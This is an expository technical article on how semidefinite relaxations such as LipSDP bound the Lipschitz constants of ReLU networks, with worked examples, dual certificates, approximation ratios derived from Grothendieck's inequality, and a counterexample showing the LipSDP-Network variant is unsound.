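# Approximation guarantees from semidefinite relaxations of ReLU network bounds

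## Networks, sensitivity bounds and approximation ratios

A ReLU network alternates linear maps with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which acts on one number at a time. Such networks are a standard model in machine learning, but a small, well-chosen change to the input can alter the output a great deal. A guarantee against this requires a proven upper bound on how much the output can change. The smallest valid bound is intractable to compute in general, so researchers settle for larger ones. Some of the best come from semidefinite relaxations, which are convex optimization problems that standard solvers handle efficiently. For networks with one hidden layer, *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) proves that these bounds are less than 1.783 times a quantity called the formal Lipschitz constant when perturbations are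 measured by their largest coordinate, and at most about 1.253 times when they are measured by Euclidean length. The proof uses inequalities that go back to Alexander Grothendieck's work on Banach spaces in the 1950s. The formal Lipschitz constant can differ from the network's actual sensitivity, and for some closely related quantities, no efficient method can guarantee an approximation within any factor unless a central conjecture of computer science is false.

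### ReLU networks and their gradients

A network with one hidden layer takes a vector x with d coordinates and computes

f(x) = u₁ ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + uₙ ReLU(wₙ·x + bₙ) + c.

Each of the n terms is a hidden neuron, with a weight vector wᵢ, a bias bᵢ and an output weight uᵢ. A deeper network feeds the neurons' values into further layers of neurons before the final weighted sum. The output here is a single number. A classifier has one output per class, but what usually matters is the difference between two class scores, which is also a single number.

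Depth below always means the number of hidden layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) also counts the final weighted sum as a layer, so its network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden layers. Similarly, much of the literature uses "two-layer network" for a network with one hidden layer.

A neuron is on at x if wᵢ·x + bᵢ is positive and off if it is negative. The activation pattern at x is the list y₁, …, yₙ with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. As long as x moves without changing the pattern, f is linear up to a constant, because a neuron that is on contributes uᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) and a neuron that is off contributes nothing. The chain rule then gives the gradient

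∇f(x) = y₁u₁w₁ + … + yₙuₙwₙ.

With more hidden layers the gradient becomes a product of weight matrices with a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones between each neighbouring pair.

The chain rule can give the wrong slope on the boundary between two activation patterns. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1. PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 and therefore computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. They prove that such errors cannot occur for almost any choice of weights and biases. In any case, a ReLU network is differentiable at almost every input, so its sensitivity is determined by the inputs at which no neuron is exactly at its threshold.

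### What an upper bound is good for

For a chosen input norm p, the Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L such that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ₚ for every pair of inputs. The two most important choices are p = 2, which measures a perturbation by its Euclidean length, and p = ∞, which measures it by the largest change to any one coordinate. The p = ∞ norm suits cases where someone may alter every pixel of an image slightly.

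Suppose a classifier gives an image a score of 5 for its top class and 3 for a rival, a margin of 2. If L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores, a perturbation of size r can reduce the margin by at most Lr, so no perturbation smaller than 2/L lets the rival win. The margin divided by L is called a certified radius. Sometimes L instead bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores, with both inputs and scores measured in the Euclidean norm. The difference between two scores can then change up to √2 times as fast as the vector does, so the certified radius is the margin divided by L√2. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) uses this form. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give the correction factor for a general ℓp norm as 2^(1−1/p), which is 2 for the max norm.

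Certifying a radius requires an upper bound on L, because the radius can be false if L is too small, whereas a value that is too large only makes the radius smaller than it could be. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prefer upper bounds for this reason. Wang and colleagues measured gradients at 200,000 sample inputs per network, which gives a lower estimate of L. Such an estimate helps to judge an upper bound but cannot certify a radius.

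A large margin does not make up for a poor bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that an ordinary network can have a far larger margin than one built to have a small Lipschitz constant, yet lose it within a far smaller distance. A loose bound can also leave points uncertified that a tighter one would certify. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) reports an experiment on handwritten digits in which a naive calculation certified barely one percent of the test points at a perturbation size of 1.58. A tighter estimate, computed directly for each pair of classes, certified a significant portion of them on the same network.

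Loose Lipschitz estimates also do damage during training. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) turned the margin condition into a training objective that in effect interpolates between an expressive, very uneven function and a constant one. If the Lipschitz estimate in this objective is much too large, training pushes the network towards a constant function more than robustness requires, and Wang and colleagues warn that accuracy can suffer significantly.

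The second quantity is the largest output a network can produce over a set of inputs. Froese and colleagues describe network verification as deciding whether every input in a given set leads to an output in a prescribed set. Let f be the rival's score minus the winner's score, and let the inputs range over a ball around the image. If an upper bound on f over the ball is below zero, no input in the ball changes the prediction. A Lipschitz bound can also show this, using the steepest slope anywhere, but bounding the largest output directly may work when the Lipschitz bound fails.

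### The true and the formal Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network equals the largest norm of its gradient, where the choice of norm depends on how perturbations are measured. If every coordinate of a perturbation δ is at most ε in absolute value, then ∇f·δ is at most ε times the 1-norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. Equality holds when each coordinate of δ has size ε and the same sign as the matching coordinate of the gradient. For Euclidean perturbations, the worst δ points along the gradient, and the gradient is also measured in the Euclidean norm. In general, if perturbations are measured in the p-norm, the gradient is measured in the q-norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

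The **true Lipschitz constant** is the largest value of ‖∇f(x)‖_q over the inputs x at which the gradient exists. Only activation patterns that some input produces count towards it, and which patterns those are depends on the weight vectors and the biases together. The **formal Lipschitz constant** drops the restriction and lets every neuron be on or off independently of the others. For one hidden layer it is

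the maximum of ‖y₁u₁w₁ + … + yₙuₙwₙ‖_q over all y₁, …, yₙ in {0, 1}.

Papers abbreviate the formal global Lipschitz constant as FGL. Wang and colleagues define it with slopes anywhere between 0 and 1, which also covers smoother activation functions. They show that for one hidden layer, using only the slopes 0 and 1 gives the same constant, because a norm is convex and so reaches its maximum over a cube of slopes at a corner. The maximum runs over all activation patterns, including those that actual inputs produce, so the FGL is never smaller than the true Lipschitz constant. The formula does not include the biases.

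A network with two neurons shows that the true and formal constants can differ. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Its weights are w₁ = u₁ = 1 and w₂ = u₂ = −1, so the chain rule gives the slope y₁ + y₂. A positive input turns on only the first neuron and a negative input only the second, so the slope is 1 either way. The slope would be 2 if both neurons were on, but no input is both positive and negative. The true constant is therefore 1, while the formal constant is 2.

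The gap does not depend on the two neurons sharing a threshold at zero. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 1), the second neuron turns on only below −1, so no input is on two thresholds at once, yet the true constant is still 1 and the formal constant is still 2. With more neurons the gap can be much wider, and a guarantee that compares a computed bound with the formal constant does not limit it.

### The norm-product bound and a running example

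The oldest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of its layers. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so only the weight matrices contribute. With one hidden layer, let W be the matrix whose rows are the wᵢ and u the vector of output weights. For Euclidean perturbations, the bound is the spectral norm of W (the largest factor by which it stretches any vector) times the Euclidean length of u. For max-norm perturbations, it is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of W times the sum of the absolute values in u. Setting some neurons' slopes to zero cannot increase either norm, so this product bounds the formal constant and hence the true one.

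A small network will serve as an example throughout. It has two inputs and three hidden neurons, no biases, and output weights all equal to 1:

f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x) + ReLU(w₃·x),

where w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2). The weight vectors have length 1 and stand at 120 degrees to one another. Here WᵀW is 3/2 times the identity matrix, so W stretches every vector by √1.5 ≈ 1.225. The vector u = (1, 1, 1) has length √3 ≈ 1.732, and the norm-product bound for Euclidean perturbations is √4.5 ≈ 2.121. For max-norm perturbations the rows of W have absolute sums 1, 1.366 and 1.366, the entries of u add up to 3, and the bound is about 4.098.

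The product is easy to compute but usually loose. One cause is poor alignment between layers, since the product is exact only if the most-stretched output of each matrix, after passing through the activations, points in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux show that for two independent random directions in a high-dimensional space, even the most favourable activation slopes achieve an alignment of only about 1/π. In an idealized network where one direction dominates each matrix, the product is therefore too large by a factor of about π per hidden layer, or roughly 100 for four hidden layers.

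A worse problem, unrelated to randomness, is that rescaling a network's weights can change the norm-product bound without changing the function. For positive λ, ReLU(λt) = λ ReLU(t), so dividing a neuron's weight vector by λ and multiplying its output weight by λ leaves the function the same. Doing this to the first neuron of the example with λ = 100 keeps the spectral norm of W at 1.225 but increases the length of u to about 100, so the norm-product bound for Euclidean perturbations rises from 2.121 to about 122.5. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that every ReLU network has an equivalent form whose product bound is arbitrarily large.

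The same freedom to rescale can also tighten the bound. For a network of width 100 trained on handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues searched for the best rescaling and lowered the norm product from 26.78 to 21.94 in half a minute. A semidefinite method reached 17.88 in just under five minutes. Rescaling does not always help, though. The function ReLU(−1000 ReLU(1000x)) is zero for every x, but its norm product is a million under every rescaling.

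### What an approximation ratio promises

A bound is sound if it is never below the exact value. The norm product is sound, and soundness is all that a certificate needs in order to be true. It places no limit on how wasteful the certificate is. A method has **approximation ratio** c if, for every network in the class under study,

exact value ≤ computed bound ≤ c × exact value.

The rescaling trick shows that the norm product has no finite approximation ratio, even for one hidden layer. A method with a finite ratio loses at most a fixed share of the certified radius. With a ratio of 1.253, the radius is at least 79 percent of what the exact constant would certify, and with a ratio of 1.783 it is at least 56 percent. Here the exact constant is whichever one the ratio is measured against.

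Some results use two-sided estimates. In *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) use estimates between R/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)R, where R is the exact value. Such an estimate may be less than R and so not be a sound bound, but multiplying it by 1 + ε gives a sound bound with ratio (1 + ε)².

Under an additive guarantee, the bound exceeds the exact value by at most a fixed amount, rather than a fixed factor. The difference matters little for Lipschitz constants, since adding a constant to f does not change any slope, but it matters a great deal for the largest output. Suppose the largest output is 1 and a method returns 2, so the ratio is 2 and the additive error is 1. Raising the final constant c by 99 changes the largest output to 100 and the bound to 101, with a ratio of 1.01. Lowering c by 1 instead changes them to 0 and 1, and no finite ratio describes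 the result. The additive error is 1 in every case. A method with any finite ratio has to return exactly 0 whenever the exact value is 0, which can be as hard as solving the problem exactly.

### Semidefinite programs

A semidefinite program maximizes a linear function of the entries of a symmetric positive semidefinite matrix X, subject to linear conditions on those entries. A matrix is symmetric positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are inner products Xᵢⱼ = vᵢ·vⱼ of some vectors v₁, …, v_k, which may lie in a space of any dimension. For example, requiring every diagonal entry to equal 1 makes every vᵢ a unit vector. Semidefinite programs are convex, so every local optimum is global, and solvers find the optimum to high accuracy in time polynomial in the size of the matrix.

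An on-off choice can be written as a sign, +1 or −1, which is a unit vector in one dimension. A problem about products of signs is therefore a problem about inner products of one-dimensional unit vectors. Allowing the vectors more dimensions turns a hard search into a semidefinite program. Every choice of signs remains available, so the maximum cannot decrease and is a sound upper bound on the original.

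The approximation guarantee depends on how much the maximum can rise when unit vectors replace signs. For example, the maximum of −(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₁s₃) over three signs is 1, because at least two of the signs must agree. The relaxation replaces each product sᵢsⱼ with the inner product vᵢ·vⱼ of two unit vectors. Three unit vectors in the plane at 120 degrees to each other have pairwise inner products of −1/2, so they reach 3/2. No three unit vectors can exceed this, because the squared length of their sum, 3 + 2(v₁·v₂ + v₂·v₃ + v₁·v₃), cannot be negative. The relaxation therefore overestimates the maximum by a factor of 1.5.

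### The vocabulary of hardness

An algorithm is efficient if its running time is polynomial in the length of its input. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer.

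Hardness of approximation means that even coming within some factor c of the exact value is NP-hard, which is a stronger statement than NP-hardness of computing the value exactly. Any-factor hardness means that this holds for every finite c. Froese and colleagues prove any-factor hardness for a ReLU network's largest output.

Two unproven hypotheses support sharper hardness results. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns systems of constraints on pairs of variables in which the value of one variable determines the value of the other. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which nearly all constraints can be satisfied together from systems in which hardly any can. If it is true, the ratios that semidefinite programs achieve for a number of problems are the best that any efficient algorithm can achieve. The Exponential Time Hypothesis states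 that no algorithm solves 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each, in less than exponential time. It implies P ≠ NP and also gives lower bounds on running time. Froese and colleagues use it to show that going through a network's linear regions one by one, which takes time of order n^d for one hidden layer, is essentially the best possible method for several of these problems.

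They also study whether a low input dimension d makes the problem easier. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time multiplied by a factor that depends only on d, however fast that factor grows. W[1]-hardness in d is strong evidence that no such algorithm exists.

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana apply both notions to the family that contains the running example, networks with one hidden layer, no biases and output weights all equal to 1. These functions are convex and easy to minimize, but deciding whether their Euclidean Lipschitz constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete (NP-hard, with solutions that are quick to check) and W[1]-hard in the input dimension. Under a standard assumption, their result also excludes schemes whose running time separates the dimension from a polynomial dependence on 1/ε. It leaves open constant-factor approximation,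 for which semidefinite programs are used.

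## Writing the formal Lipschitz constant as a semidefinite program

For one hidden layer, the formal Lipschitz constant is a maximum over on-off choices, whereas the relaxation described above works with signs. A change of variables turns the on-off choices into signs and adds one more sign.

### From on-off choices to signs

Let A = Wᵀdiag(u), where diag(u) is the diagonal matrix with the output weights on its diagonal. A has a row for each of the d input coordinates and a column for each of the n neurons. Column i is uᵢwᵢ, which is what neuron i adds to the gradient when it is on. An activation pattern s therefore produces the gradient As, and the formal constant is

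the maximum of ‖As‖_q over all s in {0, 1}ⁿ.

Rescaling a neuron does not change uᵢwᵢ, so a bound computed from A alone cannot suffer from it as the norm product does.

Now let e be the all-ones vector and substitute s = (t + e)/2. A sign tᵢ = +1 corresponds to a neuron that is on, and tᵢ = −1 to one that is off. Then As = ½(At + Ae), and the formal constant is half the maximum of ‖At + Ae‖_q over all sign vectors t. (For an activation function whose slopes lie between a and b, the substitution is s = ((b − a)t + (a + b)e)/2, and the rest of the argument is similar.)

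The relaxation replaces products of two signs with inner products, but squaring the norm of At + Ae, where Ae is the gradient with every neuron on, also produces terms that contain only one sign. Wang and colleagues multiply Ae by an extra sign t₀, which turns these terms into products of two signs. Let B = [A, Ae] be A with Ae added as a last column, so that B applied to (t, t₀) gives At + t₀Ae.

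Allowing t₀ = −1 adds candidates, but it cannot raise the maximum. A vector and its negative have the same norm, so ‖At − Ae‖_q = ‖A(−t) + Ae‖_q. Whatever value t reaches with t₀ = −1, the flipped vector −t reaches with t₀ = +1. Hence

formal constant = ½ × the maximum of ‖Bz‖_q over all z in {−1, +1}ⁿ⁺¹.

The maximum on the right is the infinity-to-q mixed norm of B, which theoretical computer scientists had studied for its own sake. Approximation results for the mixed norm therefore apply to the formal Lipschitz constant.

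The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) shows why the extra column is needed. Both of its neurons contribute a slope of 1, so A = [1, 1], Ae = 2 and B = [1, 1, 2]. Half the mixed norm of B is 4/2 = 2, the formal constant found earlier, while half the mixed norm of A is only 1.

### The programs for Euclidean and max-norm perturbations

For Euclidean perturbations q = 2, and the squared norm ‖Bz‖² is the sum of (BᵀB)ᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ over all pairs i, j. Replacing each product zᵢzⱼ by an entry Xᵢⱼ = vᵢ·vⱼ gives the program

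maximize ½ √( Σᵢⱼ (BᵀB)ᵢⱼ Xᵢⱼ ) subject to X positive semidefinite and every Xᵢᵢ = 1.

One can maximize the sum and take the square root afterwards. X has n + 1 rows, one per neuron and one for the extra sign.

For max-norm perturbations q = 1. The 1-norm of a vector is its largest inner product with a sign vector, so ‖Bz‖₁ is the maximum, over d further signs p₁, …, p_d, of the sum of Bⱼᵢpⱼzᵢ. Every product now pairs a sign for an input coordinate with a sign for a neuron (or with the extra sign). The relaxation replaces pⱼ with a unit vector gⱼ and zᵢ with a unit vector vᵢ:

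maximize ½ Σⱼᵢ Bⱼᵢ (gⱼ·vᵢ) over unit vectors g₁, …, g_d and v₀, …, vₙ.

Collecting all the inner products in one matrix makes this a semidefinite program whose matrix has n + 1 + d rows, so its size now depends on the input dimension. For images of 784 pixels and 256 hidden neurons, the matrix has 1,041 rows for the max norm and 257 for the Euclidean norm.

The optimal values of both programs are upper bounds on the formal Lipschitz constant. Grothendieck's inequalities, which the next section proves, limit how far these values can exceed it.

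### The running example solved

In the running example, the columns of A are the three weight vectors, which sum to zero, so Ae = 0 and the extra sign has no effect. If only neuron i is on, the gradient is wᵢ. If two neurons are on, it is the negative of the third weight vector, and if all or none are on, it is zero. The Euclidean formal constant is therefore 1. For max-norm perturbations, the formal constant is the largest 1-norm among the weight vectors, (1 + √3)/2 ≈ 1.366. An input that points along w₂ turns on only neuron 2, so the network's gradient there is w₂, and its true constants equal its formal ones.

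The matrix AᵀA has 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. The sum inside the Euclidean program is

3 − (v₁·v₂ + v₂·v₃ + v₁·v₃),

which is the three-sign problem of the previous section plus 3. Signs reach at most 3 + 1 = 4, and half the square root of 4 is the exact value, 1. Unit vectors at 120 degrees reach 3 + 3/2 = 9/2, so the relaxed value is ½√(9/2) = √(9/8) ≈ 1.061. The relaxation overestimates the part in brackets by a factor of 1.5 but the constant by only 6 percent, because the 3 is the same in both cases and the square root shrinks what is left.

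In the max-norm program, the rows of A are (1, −1/2, −1/2) and (0, √3/2, −√3/2). The best gⱼ points along the combination of vᵢ that it multiplies, which leaves

½ ( |v₁ − (v₂ + v₃)/2| + (√3/2) |v₂ − v₃| ).

Let 2θ be the angle between v₂ and v₃, so their sum has length 2cos θ and their difference has length 2sin θ. The best v₁ points opposite to the sum, which gives a value of ½(1 + cos θ + √3 sin θ). With signs, v₂ and v₃ are either equal, so θ = 0 and the value is 1, or opposite, so θ = 90° and the value is about 1.366. Unit vectors can form any angle, and the maximum is 3/2 at θ = 60°, where the three vectors are again at 120° to each other.

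| Perturbations | Formal constant | Semidefinite bound | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 1 | 1.061 | 2.121 |
| Max norm | 1.366 | 1.5 | 4.098 |

### The dual program

Both relaxations maximize Σᵢⱼ CᵢⱼXᵢⱼ over positive semidefinite matrices X with ones on the diagonal. For q = 2, C is ¼BᵀB, and the optimal value bounds the square of the formal constant. For q = 1, C is a symmetric matrix with n + 1 + d rows. It has ¼B in the block that pairs input coordinates with neurons, ¼Bᵀ in the mirror-image block, and zeros elsewhere. In this case, the optimal value bounds the formal constant itself.

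To derive the dual, attach a number yᵢ to each condition Xᵢᵢ = 1 and add yᵢ(1 − Xᵢᵢ) to the objective. For any X that meets the conditions, this adds nothing. The objective becomes

(y₁ + … + y_N) − Σᵢⱼ (Diag(y) − C)ᵢⱼ Xᵢⱼ,

where N is the number of rows and Diag(y) is the diagonal matrix with y on its diagonal. Now drop the conditions on the diagonal and let X be any positive semidefinite matrix, which can only raise the maximum. If Diag(y) − C is positive semidefinite, the double sum is never negative, because multiplying two positive semidefinite matrices entry by entry and adding up gives a number that is at least zero. The maximum is then y₁ + … + y_N. If Diag(y) − C is not positive semidefinite, some X makes the objective as large as one likes. The best bound of this kind is the solution of the dual program:

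minimize y₁ + … + y_N subject to Diag(y) − C being positive semidefinite.

Wang and colleagues point out that the identity matrix satisfies the primal constraints and is positive definite. Slater's condition therefore holds, so the dual minimum equals the primal maximum.

For a sign vector z, the bound takes one line to check without any theory of semidefinite programming. Since zᵢ² = 1,

zᵀCz = (y₁ + … + y_N) − zᵀ(Diag(y) − C)z ≤ y₁ + … + y_N.

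### Why the certificate has to come from the dual

The primal program is a maximization, and a solver approaches its optimum from below. Any X that satisfies the conditions gives a value no higher than the relaxed maximum, but that value may be lower than the formal constant. In the Euclidean example, the identity matrix satisfies the conditions. It corresponds to three mutually perpendicular vectors, for which the sum is 3, so the value is half the square root of 3, or 0.866, while the formal constant is 1. Using 0.866 as a Lipschitz bound would certify radii that are too large. A solver that stops early or works with limited precision can also return a value below the formal constant, though by a smaller margin.

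In the dual, every y that satisfies the condition gives a valid bound, though the bound may be loose. Such a y is called a **dual certificate**. Checking it requires only the smallest eigenvalue of one matrix, regardless of how the solver found it. In the Euclidean example, y = (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) is not optimal, but it gives a bound of √1.2 ≈ 1.095.

The optimal certificate for the Euclidean example is y = (3/8, 3/8, 3/8), with 0 for the extra sign. C has 1/4 on the diagonal and −1/8 elsewhere, so every entry of Diag(y) − C is 1/8. The corresponding quadratic form is (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)²/8, which is never negative, and the entries of y add up to 9/8. Written out for signs, the certificate is an identity:

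¼‖At‖² = 9/8 − (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)²/8.

This also explains why the relaxed value is larger than the exact one. The sum of three signs is at least 1 in absolute value, so the subtracted term is at least 1/8 and the exact value is 1. The relaxation replaces the signs with unit vectors, which can sum to zero. The subtracted term is then zero, and the relaxed value is 9/8.

For max-norm perturbations, the optimal certificate assigns 1/4 to each of the three neurons, 3/8 to each of the two input coordinates and 0 to the extra sign, for a total of 3/2. The quadratic form is then ¼|t − Aᵀp|², a squared length.

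The y that a solver returns often violates the condition slightly. If the smallest eigenvalue of Diag(y) − C is −η, adding η to every entry of y makes the matrix positive semidefinite and raises the sum by Nη. The result is a true bound, subject only to rounding error in the eigenvalue.

### The 2018 program for one hidden layer

The max-norm program was in use before anyone had proved an approximation ratio for it. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) bounds how far an attacker can raise f, the score of a wrong class minus that of the right class, by changing each pixel by at most ε. Integrating the gradient along the line from the image x to the altered image shows that f rises by at most ε times the largest 1-norm of its gradient in the ball around x. The paper then replaces this largest norm with the formal constant.

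Raghunathan and colleagues compared the remaining quadratic problem over a cube to MAXCUT, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Michel Goemans and David Williamson had approximated MAXCUT with a semidefinite program in 1995, and Raghunathan and colleagues used the same method, including the shift from {0, 1} to signs and the extra variable. Their program differs from the q = 1 program above in two ways, neither of which affects the optimal value. First, its objective uses a symmetric matrix with a factor of ¼, where Wang and colleagues use a matrix with a single nonzero block and a factor of ½. The two give the same sum because X is symmetric. Second, it allows diagonal entries of X below 1. The objective does not involve the diagonal of X, so raising those entries to 1 does not change the objective's value.

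The program depends only on the weights, so solving it once for each pair of classes gives a bound that holds for every image. But the slope it bounds may occur far from a given image in the input space.

Their main use of the program was in training, where solving it afresh at each step would have been too slow. They used the dual instead, in the form

N × (the largest eigenvalue of M − Diag(c), or 0 if that is negative) + the sum of the positive entries of c,

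where M is 4C and c is any vector at all. This is the repair described above, built into the formula: the eigenvalue term supplies whatever c lacks. Gradient descent adjusted c together with the network's weights, and at every step the current c certified the current network. On handwritten digits, the resulting network had a test error of 4.2 percent, and the certificate limited the error under any attack with ε = 0.1 to 35 percent.

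They compared their bound with a simpler one, the Euclidean norm product multiplied by √d. The factor of √d is needed because a perturbation of at most ε per coordinate can have Euclidean length up to ε√d. In the running example, the simpler bound is √2 × 2.121 = 3, which is lower than the max-norm product of 4.098 but twice the semidefinite bound.

Raghunathan and colleagues presented the relaxation as a tractable upper bound but gave no limit on how far it could exceed the formal constant. Wang and colleagues gave one four years later.

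### LipSDP for one hidden layer

For Euclidean perturbations, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) derived an equivalent program in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. Their method, LipSDP, is based on ideas from control theory and does not involve signs or mixed norms.

Take two inputs that differ by Δx. The input to neuron i changes by aᵢ = wᵢ·Δx, from which the bias cancels, and its output changes by some amount bᵢ. Between any two points, the slope of ReLU is at least 0 and at most 1, so bᵢ lies between 0 and aᵢ. One quadratic inequality expresses this:

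bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≥ 0.

The network's output changes by u·b. LipSDP searches for multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 and a number ρ, as small as possible, such that

(u·b)² + 2 Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≤ ρ|Δx|²

for all vectors Δx and b, including those that no pair of inputs produces. When Δx and b do come from a pair of inputs, the sum over i is at least zero. Dropping it leaves (u·b)² ≤ ρ|Δx|², so √ρ bounds the Lipschitz constant. The condition compares two quadratic expressions in Δx and b. It therefore amounts to a matrix being positive semidefinite, and the entries of that matrix are linear in ρ and the λᵢ, so minimizing ρ is a semidefinite program. The method also works for networks with several outputs and for other activation functions, given a lower and an upper limit on their slopes.

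As *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) explains, the norm-product bound needs only an activation function with Lipschitz constant 1, whose slopes could be anywhere from −1 to 1, whereas LipSDP uses the fact that the slopes are never negative. In the running example, slopes between −1 and 1 would allow a gradient of length 2 instead of 1.

LipSDP's optimum for the running example is λᵢ = 3/2 for every neuron and ρ = 9/8, and checking it takes a few lines. Since WᵀW is 3/2 times the identity, |Δx|² is 2/3 of a₁² + a₂² + a₃². The condition then rearranges to

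(b₁ + b₂ + b₃)² ≤ 3 Σᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ/2)².

The weight vectors add up to zero, and so do the aᵢ. Subtracting aᵢ/2 from each bᵢ therefore leaves the sum on the left unchanged, and the inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for three numbers. The bound is √(9/8), the same as for the q = 2 program.

This agreement holds in general. Wang and colleagues express the formal constant as a second quadratic problem, with Δx and b as variables and the slope inequalities as constraints, and show that LipSDP is the dual of that problem's semidefinite relaxation. On five trained networks with 8 to 256 hidden neurons, LipSDP and the q = 2 program gave the same values to three decimal places.

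Two ways of writing the same exact problem can have different relaxations, so the agreement needs an argument. In the relaxation of the second problem, Δx becomes a matrix R whose squared entries add up to 1. The change in neuron i's input becomes the vector rᵢ = Rᵀwᵢ, and the change in its output becomes a vector bᵢ with bᵢ·(rᵢ − bᵢ) ≥ 0. This confines bᵢ to the ball that has the line from 0 to rᵢ as a diameter. The length of Σuᵢbᵢ is its largest inner product with a unit vector g, and the best choice of each bᵢ in its ball gives

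½ Σᵢ ( uᵢ rᵢ·g + |uᵢ||rᵢ| ).

The q = 2 program leads to the same expression. Half the square root of its objective is the Frobenius norm of the matrix Σuᵢwᵢ(vᵢ + v₀)ᵀ/2. That norm is the largest inner product with a matrix R of Frobenius norm 1, and choosing each vᵢ to maximize this inner product gives the formula above with v₀ in place of g. The extra sign in this program therefore corresponds to the output direction in the other. Maximizing over R and the unit vector gives the same value for both programs, for every network with one hidden layer and a single output.

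Multiplying a Euclidean bound by √d gives a max-norm bound, as Fazlyab and colleagues note. In the running example, √2 × 1.061 is 1.5, which matches the value of the q = 1 program, but only because the example is symmetric. For images of 784 pixels the factor is 28, and Wang and colleagues consider such conversions too loose to be useful.

### Three variants, one of them unsound

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP, which differ in how many multipliers they use. LipSDP-Neuron is the version described above, with one multiplier per neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per hidden layer, which makes the program smaller and the bound looser. LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons and was supposed to be the most accurate.

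In the running example, the optimal multipliers are all equal, so LipSDP-Layer gives the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron. If we rescale the first neuron by 100, as in the previous section, LipSDP-Neuron still gives 1.061, because it has the same value as a program that depends only on A. LipSDP-Layer now gives about 61.2, half of the norm product, because its single multiplier must be large enough for the neuron with output weight 100, which makes it far too large for the others.

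LipSDP-Network relies on the idea that all neurons share one activation function. The slope between any two points on the graph of ReLU lies between 0 and 1, even if the points belong to different neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues wrongly concluded from this that if two neurons' inputs change by a₁ and a₂ and their outputs change by b₁ and b₂, then b₁ − b₂ always lies between 0 and a₁ − a₂. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with two ReLU neurons. One neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and the other's from 0 to 1, so the inputs change by 1.5 and 1, and the outputs change by 0 and 1. The difference between the input changes is 0.5 and the difference between the output changes is −1, giving a slope of −2.

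The gap in the original proof comes from a change of origin. The proof describes each neuron by a shifted function, which gives the change in output when the input moves away from a starting value. It then applies a lemma for neurons that share one function. But the starting values differ from neuron to neuron, so the shifted functions differ too. If a ReLU neuron's input starts at −1.5, increasing it by 1 leaves the output unchanged, whereas the same increase from 0 raises the output by 1.

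Pauli and colleagues constructed a network with two hidden tanh neurons that follows the cosine to within 0.0843 between −π/2 and π/2, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. LipSDP-Network certifies every positive number as an upper bound on that constant. The same thing happens with ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1), which has slope 1 between −1 and 1. Both of its neurons have input weight 1, so any change in x changes their inputs equally. The false condition then forces their outputs to change equally, so the network's output, which is their difference, would have to be constant.

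Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the bounds from LipSDP-Network almost matched a simple lower bound, and took this as a sign of accuracy. But a method that can return values that are too small would also give results close to a lower bound, so the match could not show whether the method was tight or unsound. Wang and colleagues also point out that improving on the ratio √(π/2) for the infinity-to-2 norm is NP-hard, so an efficient method much tighter than LipSDP-Neuron should arouse suspicion. This is only a hint, since a valid method could be tighter on most networks without improving the worst case.

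The counterexamples do not affect LipSDP-Neuron or LipSDP-Layer, because both apply the slope condition to one neuron at a time. Pauli and colleagues restated the theorem with a diagonal matrix of multipliers, which removes the terms that couple pairs of neurons. Later work uses this diagonal version, including *ECLipsE* (2024) and *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025).

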